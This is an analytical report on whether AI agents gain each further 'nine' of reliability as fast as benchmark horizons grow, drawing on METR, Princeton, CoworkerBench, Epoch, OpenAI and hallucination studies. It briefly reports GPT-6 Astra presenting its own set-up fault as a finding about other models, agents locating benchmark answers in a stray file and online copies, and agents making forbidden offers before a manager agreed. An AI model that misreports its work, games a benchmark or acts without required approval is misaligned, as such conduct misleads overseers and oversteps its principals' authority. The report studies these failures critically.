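Experiments on single steps show more directly how failures build up. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes a test that requires almost no planning or knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, and at every turn it had to add the number for a given word to a running total. When models answered without reasoning first, all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

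Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the model's history and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history had no errors, but they too got worse when it did.

This effect begins only after a model's first mistake, so it cannot change the chance of a flawless run. It matters for tasks where an agent could still recover from a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most recent agents use models trained this way, so the effect probably won't be a lasting obstacle to further nines.

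The paper also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. On a test of single steps, they would score 99.99% and 99.81%. Few benchmarks could detect that difference, even though GPT-5 can do a task 18 times as long. The additions are far more uniform than real work, so these figures are weak evidence of how many nines either model has on other tasks.

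### Curves that agree at 80% and differ at 99%

Steady doubling of time horizons would not add nines at a steady rate under two of the alternative curves that METR fitted. One is the standard curve with success capped at 99.5%. The other is a Cauchy curve, an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% extremely slowly.

Each of the four curves in the table is set so that its 50% horizon is 5.5 times its 80% horizon. The table shows how many times the horizon must double for each curve to reach higher success rates on tasks of a fixed length.

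| Curve | From 50% to 90% | From 90% to 99% | From 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Weibull | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 3.9 | 5.3 | never |
| Cauchy | 5.5 | 51 | 512 |

Up to 90% reliability, the curves differ by less than two doublings, or about six months at the current pace. Beyond that, depending on the curve, each nine takes as long as the last, each takes ten times as long as the last, or progress stops before the third nine. Fifty-one doublings at 3.6 months each would take 15 years.

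In METR's test on hidden tasks, the Weibull and the capped curve did about as well as the standard one. METR did not list the Cauchy curve as doing so, so the Cauchy figures are best read as an extreme case. The cap deserves more attention, but METR set it at 99.5% by hand and says it did not consider the choice carefully. It was thinking of research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. The cap is also the same for every model, so the fit cannot show whether newer models have a higher one. If they do, the pace of further nines would depend on how fast the cap rises.

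The first two curves can also differ by more than the table suggests. In the table, they agree at both 50% and 80%, and their 99% horizons differ only about twofold. But Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the fit with METR's type of curve. Part of that twentyfold gap must come from the two fits disagreeing at lower success rates too. Ord says METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better overall, but slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

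Nguyen and Fithian's second model assumes that the difficulty of tasks of the same length varies along a bell curve. Under that assumption, very hard tasks are so rare that, once models have mastered most tasks of a given length, each further nine takes fewer doublings than the last, until the number levels off at that needed for a single task.

Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on how an analysis treats this variation. Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates a task of average difficulty for its length from one picked at random. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put the 80% horizon at 21 minutes for the average task but only 0.8 minutes for the random one, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. METR's researchers replied that their method already comes close to the random-task version, because it fits the curve to every task. A statistician who works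 with METR had built a model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI systems. The statistician suggested that Moss's estimates were so low because the analysis included tasks whose human time was only an expert's guess, and so treated errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty.

### METR's case for the same trend at 99%

METR does not report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. For example, if the horizon ratio is 5.5, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of about 8 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about 30 seconds. A measured 99% horizon would also be more sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method.

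In its January 2026 note, METR estimated that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, but its whole suite has only 228. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of those 300 tasks if it tried each once. Scoring errors would therefore have to affect far fewer than 1% of tasks. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

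METR nevertheless expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. In the original data, their doubling times were 212 and 213 days. But both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the match mainly shows that the fitted slope had no strong trend. Going from 50% to 80% also adds only 0.4 nines, while going from 80% to 99% adds another 1.3.

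METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon. This is a reasonable default, since the rates would differ only if the shape of the curve changed. But the time per nine also depends on how far apart the horizons are. On the curve capped at 99.5%, both horizons double every 3.6 months, yet no model ever reaches 99.9%, however short the task.

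## Do agents become more consistent as they become more accurate?

METR's curves show an agent's average success rate across many tasks. An agent that averages 70% might have a 70% chance on every task, or it might always complete seven tasks in ten and never the other three. The agent's owner has to check everything in the first case, but in the second can find out which seven tasks always succeed and stop checking them.

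Real agents lie between these extremes. As they have become more accurate, they complete more tasks every time. In some cases they also complete more tasks only some of the time, apparently because they succeed at many tasks occasionally before they succeed reliably. This inconsistency makes agents with middling success rates harder to trust, but it has little effect on the time per nine in the long run.

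### Solved once, or solved every time

Researchers tell the two extremes apart by running each task several times. For k runs, pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once, and pass^k is the share that it solves every time. If the runs are independent and the agent has a chance p of solving a particular task on each run, its chance of solving that task at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of solving it every time is p^k. Averaging these chances over all tasks gives the expected pass@k and pass^k.

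| Agent | One run | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | 70% | 97% | 34% |
| Always solves 70% of tasks, never the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent solves inconsistently, in some runs but not all.

GPT-5 was closer to the bottom row on METR's tasks near its 50% horizon. On about two thirds of those tasks, it either succeeded in all six runs or failed in all six. With an even chance of success in each run, it would have done so on only about 3% of them.

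### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran the broadest study of whether consistency improves with accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the data formats and made tools fail at random.

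By "reliability" they mean more than a low failure rate. They use twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined measure of error |
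| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the breaches are |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and excludes safety. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports 20.5% accuracy and 0.70 reliability on τ-bench for one of the oldest models. Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page reports 79.5% and 0.89 for one of the newest. On GAIA, the least accurate model scored 12.9% and 0.69, and the most accurate scored 79.2% and 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page.

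These numbers make the lag look larger than it is, because a score that starts at 0.70 has only 0.30 left to gain. Comparing proportional changes is fairer. Between the two τ-bench models, the failure rate fell by a factor of 3.9 and the shortfall from perfect reliability fell by a factor of 2.7. Between the two GAIA models, they fell by factors of 4.2 and 1.9. Reliability still lagged behind accuracy, and by more on GAIA.

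The groups also improved at different rates. Newer models' confidence matches their average success rate much more closely, and they break fewer rules. But on GAIA they are no better at identifying which tasks they have failed. Most agents handle broken tools well, while some still lose accuracy when a request is reworded.

### A consistency score that can fall as agents improve

The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. For each task, it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and the agent's score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task 10% or 90% of the time scores 0.64 on it, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% on a task therefore gets a lower consistency score.

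This effect shows in the GAIA results, where the least accurate model scores 0.84 for outcome consistency and GPT-5.5, with an accuracy of 62.8%, scores only 0.60. Rabanser and colleagues report a similar pattern on GAIA's hardest questions, where some models score higher, probably because they fail every time. They also find that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models have more ways of solving a task. Some of that difference may arise only because the formula gives high scores for consistent failure.

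One way to cancel out the formula's bias is to compare models whose accuracies are equally far from 50%. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76, while GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 79.5% and a consistency of 0.83. On GAIA, a model with 73.3% accuracy scores 0.84 for consistency, while two models with about 26% accuracy score 0.75 and 0.82. The more accurate models therefore seem somewhat more consistent, although τ-bench's 26 airline tasks are too few to be sure that the 0.07 difference there is real.

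The formula can't explain the whole lag, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score. Older figures need more care because, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula in the first version of the study gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. The scores of 30% to 75% that the team reported in February 2026 were therefore, in effect, the share of tasks with the same result in all five runs. The team also found that agents could find GAIA's answers in a stray file and in online copies, and blocked both before producing the final results.

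### What the Princeton study says about time per nine

The paper provides very little evidence on whether each additional nine takes as long as the last, because its reliability score is not a failure rate and no agent averaged more than 80% accuracy (0.7 nines) across the two benchmarks.

On τ-bench, the odds of failure fell 15-fold between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, which came out about two years apart. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes roughly 20 months, at the upper end of the 15 to 20 months that METR's curve implies at the latest doubling time. But Haiku was the smallest model in its family, so the comparison probably exaggerates progress, and it doesn't measure progress at success rates above 80%.

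In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of their paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reject a straight-line projection that would take agents to 100% reliability in three years. They expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, which is Karpathy's equal-work rule applied to their reliability score. They also think that unattended high-stakes work needs three to five nines of accuracy, and doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that.

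### Repeated working days

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models and uses pass^k itself. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent spends a simulated working day in an organisation where another language model plays its colleagues. A run passes only if the agent does everything on a list of required actions and nothing on a list of forbidden ones. The work is technically easy, but the agent has to judge when to hold off, which colleague must agree to a step and which facts it can share with customers.

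For example, in one task a network broadcast displaces a local TV show, and the agent must not offer the show's advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed this rule in one run and made the offer too early in the other two.

The table gives results for six models at their highest reasoning effort, with three runs per task. The last column is the pass^3 that each model would get if every task were equally hard for it.

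| Model | One run | pass@3 | pass^3 | Solved inconsistently | pass^3 if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 31.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% | 45.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 29.0% | 16.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% | 47.0% | 10.4% |
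| Kimi K3.1 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 19.2% | 0.6% |

Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the clearest example of how failures cluster. If its chance of success were 18.2% on every task, it would be unlikely to solve even one task in all three attempts. It solved eight tasks in all three attempts and 73% of the tasks in none. A long tail of hard cases would produce this pattern.

Comparing GPT-6 Astra with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, suggests that a model can become less consistent as it becomes more accurate. The share of tasks that never worked fell from 39% to 16%, but the share that always worked rose only from 40% to 50%. The share that worked in only some runs rose from 21% to 34%. More reasoning effort had a similar effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, raising its single-run success from 20% to 47% and its share of inconsistent tasks from 30% to 47%.

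Some inconsistency is unavoidable at middling success rates, so Barres and colleagues also report how often two runs of a task agree beyond what chance would produce. On this measure, 0 means that every task is equally likely to succeed, and 1 means that each task either always succeeds or always fails. Across their 20 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the ten most accurate average 0.56 and the ten least accurate average 0.42, which again suggests that better agents are slightly more consistent. However, the two most accurate, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, score only 0.47 and 0.39, while GPT-6 Astra scores 0.72. The margins of error are about 0.14 either way, so the drop from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is probably real, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend.

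Some of the agent's inconsistency may come from the simulated colleagues. Most of what they say is unscripted, so the agent never faces exactly the same day twice. The benchmark also includes only tasks that at least one of four models failed during development. GPT-6 Astra was one of the four, which may have lowered its scores relative to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Grading adds little noise, since the model that judges the runs gave the same verdict on 98% of them when it graded each one three times.

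### Random and systematic errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is random by running models repeatedly on the same problems, including science questions and coding tasks. They split the error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models spent longer reasoning or acting. Larger models had a smaller share of error from variance on easy problems, but the same or a larger share on hard ones.

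CoworkerBench errors can be split the same way if a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Variance then accounts for about 14% of GPT-6 Astra's error and 36% of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Part of this increase is automatic, because when an agent passes a task 90% of the time, variance makes up 90% of its error on that task under this formula. Even for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent, nearly two thirds of the error is systematic.

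A failure that occurs in only some runs can also have a systematic cause. Barres and colleagues showed five models completed runs, without the list of checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. The models read GPT-6.2 Astra's two failed runs of the advertiser task 30 times in total and approved every time. In 19 of those readings, they described the premature offer and defended it. Current models seem to share a mistaken view of whose decision the offer was, and whether that view causes a failure depends on what happens during the day.

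Such errors may also decline more slowly than others. Nine models ran at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, they failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often. Across 15 models, a general index of capability correlated strongly with success on most checks (r = 0.87) but only weakly with whether a model kept information confidential (r = 0.30). An agent could therefore gain nines faster on some parts of a job than on others.

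### How many nines consistency costs

Requiring success in every one of k runs lowers an agent's reliability by at most log₁₀(k) nines. If an agent fails a share f of single runs, the share of tasks with at least one failure in k runs is between f and k × f, however the failures cluster. For three runs, the reduction is at most 0.48 nines, so an agent with three nines on single runs has at least 2.5 on pass^3.

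Because this difference cannot keep growing, both measures give the same time per nine over a long enough period. Agents must also become consistent eventually as their accuracy rises, because at 99% success on single runs, no more than 3% of tasks can have mixed results over three runs.

Over a short period, single-run reliability and pass^3 can improve at different rates. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 0.20 nines over GPT-6 Astra on single runs but only 0.08 on pass^3. The gap between single-run and all-runs reliability also grows with the number of runs. If failures are independent, an employer who needs a thousand correct runs in a row needs three more nines of per-run reliability than one who needs a single correct run. At 15 to 20 months per nine, the first employer would wait about four or five years longer.

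## Does reliability on real work rise as fast as on test tasks?

Employers need agents to succeed at their own work, which can differ a lot from a benchmark. The most detailed recent figures come from OpenAI, whose agents succeed about half the time on research tasks that would take a person two or three hours. On METR's tests, comparable models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person about a working week. But success on OpenAI's own tasks has risen about as fast as benchmark results, so the gap there seems to be large but not clearly growing. A broader study of office work found higher success rates but much slower progress.

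### Agents on researchers' own tasks

OpenAI's researchers hand work to coding agents throughout the day, and the company has twice reported how often the agents succeed. The first report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. It grouped tasks by how long they would have taken a person and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. This exclusion probably makes the agents look more reliable than they are, since tasks with clear outcomes tend to be the ones that suit agents.

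Agents' success generally rose between January and July, but researchers often helped. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a researcher stepped in at least once. OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal allowed for human direction, so agents didn't have to finish such tasks reliably on their own to meet it.

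The November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), used a new method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On the shorter tasks, the failure rate fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, a gain of 0.15 nines. At that rate, a full nine would take nearly four years. But while most attempts still fail, the odds of failure are a better guide to future progress. Those odds fell by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. At that pace, the odds fall tenfold in about 15 months on the shorter tasks and 13 months on the longer ones, slightly faster than the 15 to 20 months that METR's curve implies.

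### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the rise could come from better delegation. Success rates differ enough between kinds of work for this to matter. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. If agents did only these two kinds of task and never improved at either, moving 39% of the work from serving code to monitoring would raise their average success rate from 25% to 46%.

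OpenAI's September report showed some shift of this kind, with a notable increase in agents' monitoring work between January and August. But it also showed that researchers were delegating more high-level tasks, which are probably harder than other tasks of the same length and would lower the success rate. It is unclear which effect was larger. OpenAI could find out by giving its current agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

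The same spread makes a single success rate for "AI research" misleading. The odds of failure are 11 times higher on serving code than on monitoring, a gap equal to about 14 to 16 months of progress at the pace above.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work led by its model Claude. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The share is not a success rate, so it cannot be converted into nines.

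### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that data from inside AI companies contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam uses OpenAI's November report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results. Naam's main claims are that 80% horizons are tens of times shorter inside these companies than benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

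Naam estimates benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizons that METR would be expected to measure. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this index to compare models' overall capability. The table gives the ratios, along with those for *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast from 2025. Naam puts the second row's horizon at 26.7 hours. Dividing that by the row's two ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the other horizons follow from those.

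| Source of the expected 80% horizon | Expected horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score of the matching model | 6 to 7 hours | 33 | 41 |
| Index trend for the best models, 1 September | 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027* | 17 to 22 hours | 111 | 114 |

The first row is the fairest comparison because it matches each company's data with its own model. METR's latest results suggest an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, and the first row's figure is much closer to that than 26.7 hours is.

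The two OpenAI success rates for October provide a rough check on Naam's 12 minutes. Fitting METR's curve to them, with each rate placed at the middle of its time band (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a slope of 0.66 and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. That is close to Naam's figure, and would make the benchmark estimate about 24 times too long instead of 33. But it relies on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes. At 50%, which requires much less extrapolation, the gap is smaller but still large. The fitted horizon is a little over 2 hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tests.

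The claim about slow growth is weaker because it depends on whether the March slope of 1.0 is really steeper. The table shows both horizons first with a separate slope for each month, then with the average slope of 0.83 for both.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 min | 2h 13m | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |
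| 50% horizon, same slope | 37 min | 2h 30m | 4.1-fold |
| 80% horizon, same slope | 7 min | 28 min | 4.1-fold |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon barely grew, as Naam argues, but with a shared slope both horizons doubled about every three and a half months, almost exactly METR's latest trend. A shared slope also predicted hidden results better than separate slopes did on METR's own data, so the shared-slope reading is at least as plausible. Two time bands are too few to settle the question, and the four months covered by Naam's growth claim are too short.

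### Three objections to Naam's comparison

One of the three objections Naam lists is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure. This matters most for the ratios of 133 and 177, which depend on a horizon about three times as long as METR's recent results suggest. It matters much less for the ratios of 33 and 41, because METR's results give a similar expected horizon without the index.

Another objection is that Anthropic might be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Public tests give this objection little support. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index in October. Anthropic may have stronger unreleased models, but that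 would not explain why OpenAI's agents do so much worse on OpenAI's work than on benchmarks.

The most serious objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Benchmark designers usually check that a task has a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault without giving it the access it needs, or to make an unworkable idea work. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks in both bands were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16, and the gap with benchmarks would shrink from 24-fold to 9-fold. The gap would close only if roughly half of all the tasks were impossible, which seems too many. Even a small share of impossible tasks would matter for later nines, though, because the error rate could not fall below that share, as with broken benchmark tasks.

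The rule about interventions also makes the gap look wider, because a researcher may step in when plans change, or to save a few minutes, even though the agent would have succeeded alone. In OpenAI's September report, assisted successes made up half of all successes on tasks of four to eight hours. If that was still true in October, the success rate with help would be about 70%, twice the unassisted 35%. Some of those agents did need the help, so the fair figure to compare with METR's tests is somewhere between 35% and 70%. Naam is probably right that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task agents can do reliably inside these companies, but the overstatement could be closer to a factor of 10 than 30.

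### Work that passes the tests but not the review

Automatic scoring accounts for part of the gap. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review code that agents had written for a popular benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human code that the projects had accepted. The agents could not revise their code in response to comments, as a human contributor would, so the result may overstate how much of the code could not be fixed.

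If maintainers always rejected half of the passing changes, an agent that passed every test would still have only 0.3 nines. Any further progress would have to come from reducing the faults that tests miss. METR's study found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than test scores.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of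 a fault in its set-up.

Epoch then tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Again, none of the six models, including the two that led Epoch's index, met the employee standard. A pass mark this strict can hide a lot of progress, as it does on tasks with many steps. If a task has ten independent requirements, raising success on each from 65% to 90% raises the chance of meeting all ten from 1% to 35%.

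Epoch's choice of tasks also hides progress. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that work. Dropping tasks that models have mastered is sensible for a test of what AI still cannot do, but it means success rates will stay low even while agents take over more of the job.

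Models do worst where quality is hardest to check. In METR's November update, according to Newsroom America, METR staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But in OpenAI's figures, agents also failed at three quarters of the work on serving code, even though engineers can test that code.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

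Two broader measures suggest very different rates of progress. One of them, the Remote Labor Index, tests agents on complete freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The odds of failure fell by a factor of 7.5 over those nine months, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in about 10 months. This is faster than on OpenAI's tasks, but the best agent initially succeeded on only one project in forty, so a few more or fewer successes at the start would change the pace considerably. The newer models also ran with better scaffolding,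 the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

The slower estimate comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues in which workers graded AI output on tasks from their own occupations. The workers gave over 17,000 ratings across more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person three or four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

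That level was higher than on METR's suite at the time, where GPT-5's 50% horizon was a little over 2 hours. So real work is not always harder for AI than benchmarks, especially when workers are asked only whether the output is good enough to use. But progress was much slower. At the pace the study measured, cutting the odds of failure tenfold takes about five or six years.

The title refers to two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from failing to succeeding on a narrow group of tasks. In a rising tide, it improves gradually on almost everything. The study found a rising tide, because success depended so little on task length. At the slope Mertens and colleagues estimated, a model that succeeds at 65% of one-hour tasks succeeds at about 59% of ten-hour tasks. At the average slope on METR's suite, it would succeed at only about 20%. OpenAI's figures give slopes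 close to METR's, so the flat slope is not a general feature of real work. The flat slope may come from the kind of tasks studied, or from graders who disagree about what counts as good enough, which would make success rates on easy and hard tasks look more alike.

If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to succeed 80% to 95% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2029, at a minimally sufficient standard. Success rates close to 100% would take several more years. Measured rates could take even longer to reach that level, because the workers grading the answers disagree and would sometimes reject adequate ones.

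### Which series can give a time per nine

Measuring how long each nine takes requires a fixed set of tasks, tracked long enough for the failure rate to fall a long way. The table compares the series that report success rates at more than one date.

| Series | Period | Success rate | Fixed set of tasks? | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 to 4 hours | 7 months | 23% to 46% | No | 0.15 |
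| OpenAI, 4 to 8 hours | 7 months | 13% to 35% | No | 0.13 |
| Remote Labor Index | 9 months | 2.5% to 16.1% | Yes | 0.07 |
| Mertens and colleagues, 3 to 4 hours | about 15 months | 50% to 65% | Broadly | 0.15 |

Mertens and colleagues come closest to meeting both conditions, and their estimate of 7 to 9 years is the only direct one for real work. But they extrapolated to a whole nine from a gain of about a sixth of one, and their data don't include models from 2026. The Remote Labor Index could give a better answer if its makers keep testing new models on the same projects, although the best agent still fails five out of six projects.

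## Have hallucination rates fallen with each generation of language models?

AI agents still fail at real tasks so often that nobody has yet seen their failure rate on them fall tenfold. False statements are rarer than failed tasks. In late 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 1% of its best model's factual claims were wrong on prompts modelled on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Rates of hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact, might therefore show sooner how long the second and third nines take.

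Hallucination rates have fallen since early 2025, but not with every generation. On one test they doubled between two of OpenAI's models in April 2025, and on another they rose slightly that November. The tests that stayed the same between models imply gains of 0.3 to 1.4 nines a year. The fastest gain came from a model that declined more questions but gave no more correct answers than its predecessor.

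### Ways of counting false statements

On a test of short factual questions, a model gets some share of the questions right (r), gets some wrong (w) and declines the rest (d). "Hallucination rate" can then mean any of these:

- wrong answers as a share of all questions, w
- wrong answers as a share of attempted questions, w/(r + w)
- wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right, w/(w + d).

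The last of these measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. All three depend on what the model can recall or work out, and on how readily it abstains when it can do neither.

Summarisation tests instead give the model an article to summarise, and a grader checks whether the summary contains claims that the article doesn't support. The model needs no outside knowledge, so memorised facts help little.

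The hallucination rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer, because one false claim is enough to count a whole answer as wrong. A model that makes fewer errors per claim can still give as many flawed answers if it makes more claims in each one.

### The reversal of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, successors to o1, its first full reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The system card, a safety report published with the new models, reports results on PersonQA, which tests models on public facts about people. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

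The first two rows below come from the card. The others are calculated from them, assuming both figures are shares of all questions. This assumption is consistent with how OpenAI later broke down results on a similar test.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Declined | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 25% | 36% | 57% |
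| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

o3 knew more than o1 and still hallucinated twice as often. Out of every 100 questions, it attempted 29 more than o1 did, which brought 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI gave much the same explanation, that o3 makes more claims overall and so makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. It said that more research was needed to understand the cause.

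OpenAI attributed o4-mini's hallucinations to its size, saying that small models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The table supports this, since o4-mini attempted more questions than o1 but got fewer right.

The effect was much weaker on SimpleQA, a public set of about four thousand short factual questions. o1 answered 44% of them incorrectly and o3 51%. But o1 had declined only 9%, so o3 had little room to attempt more. The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it got.

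Reasoning itself can't explain the gap in hallucination rates between o1 and o3, because both were reasoning models that OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Something more specific must have changed between them, such as what the training rewarded. Some people do blame reasoning, including CodingFleet, which claims in a blog post comparing 2026 models that reasoning modes raise hallucination rates two- to threefold in every model family.

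### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of why models guess, came out five months later from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It gives separate explanations for the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. In post-training, its developer rewards some kinds of answer over others.

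Their argument about pretraining starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose someone uses a pretrained model as a classifier, calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model often misclassifies statements of some kind, it must also often produce false ones. Roughly,

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification.

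The 2 comes from the classifier's test, which is half true statements and half false ones. When a fact is impossible to learn, a classifier at best gets half the statements about it wrong, while a model that has to state the fact may be wrong nearly every time.

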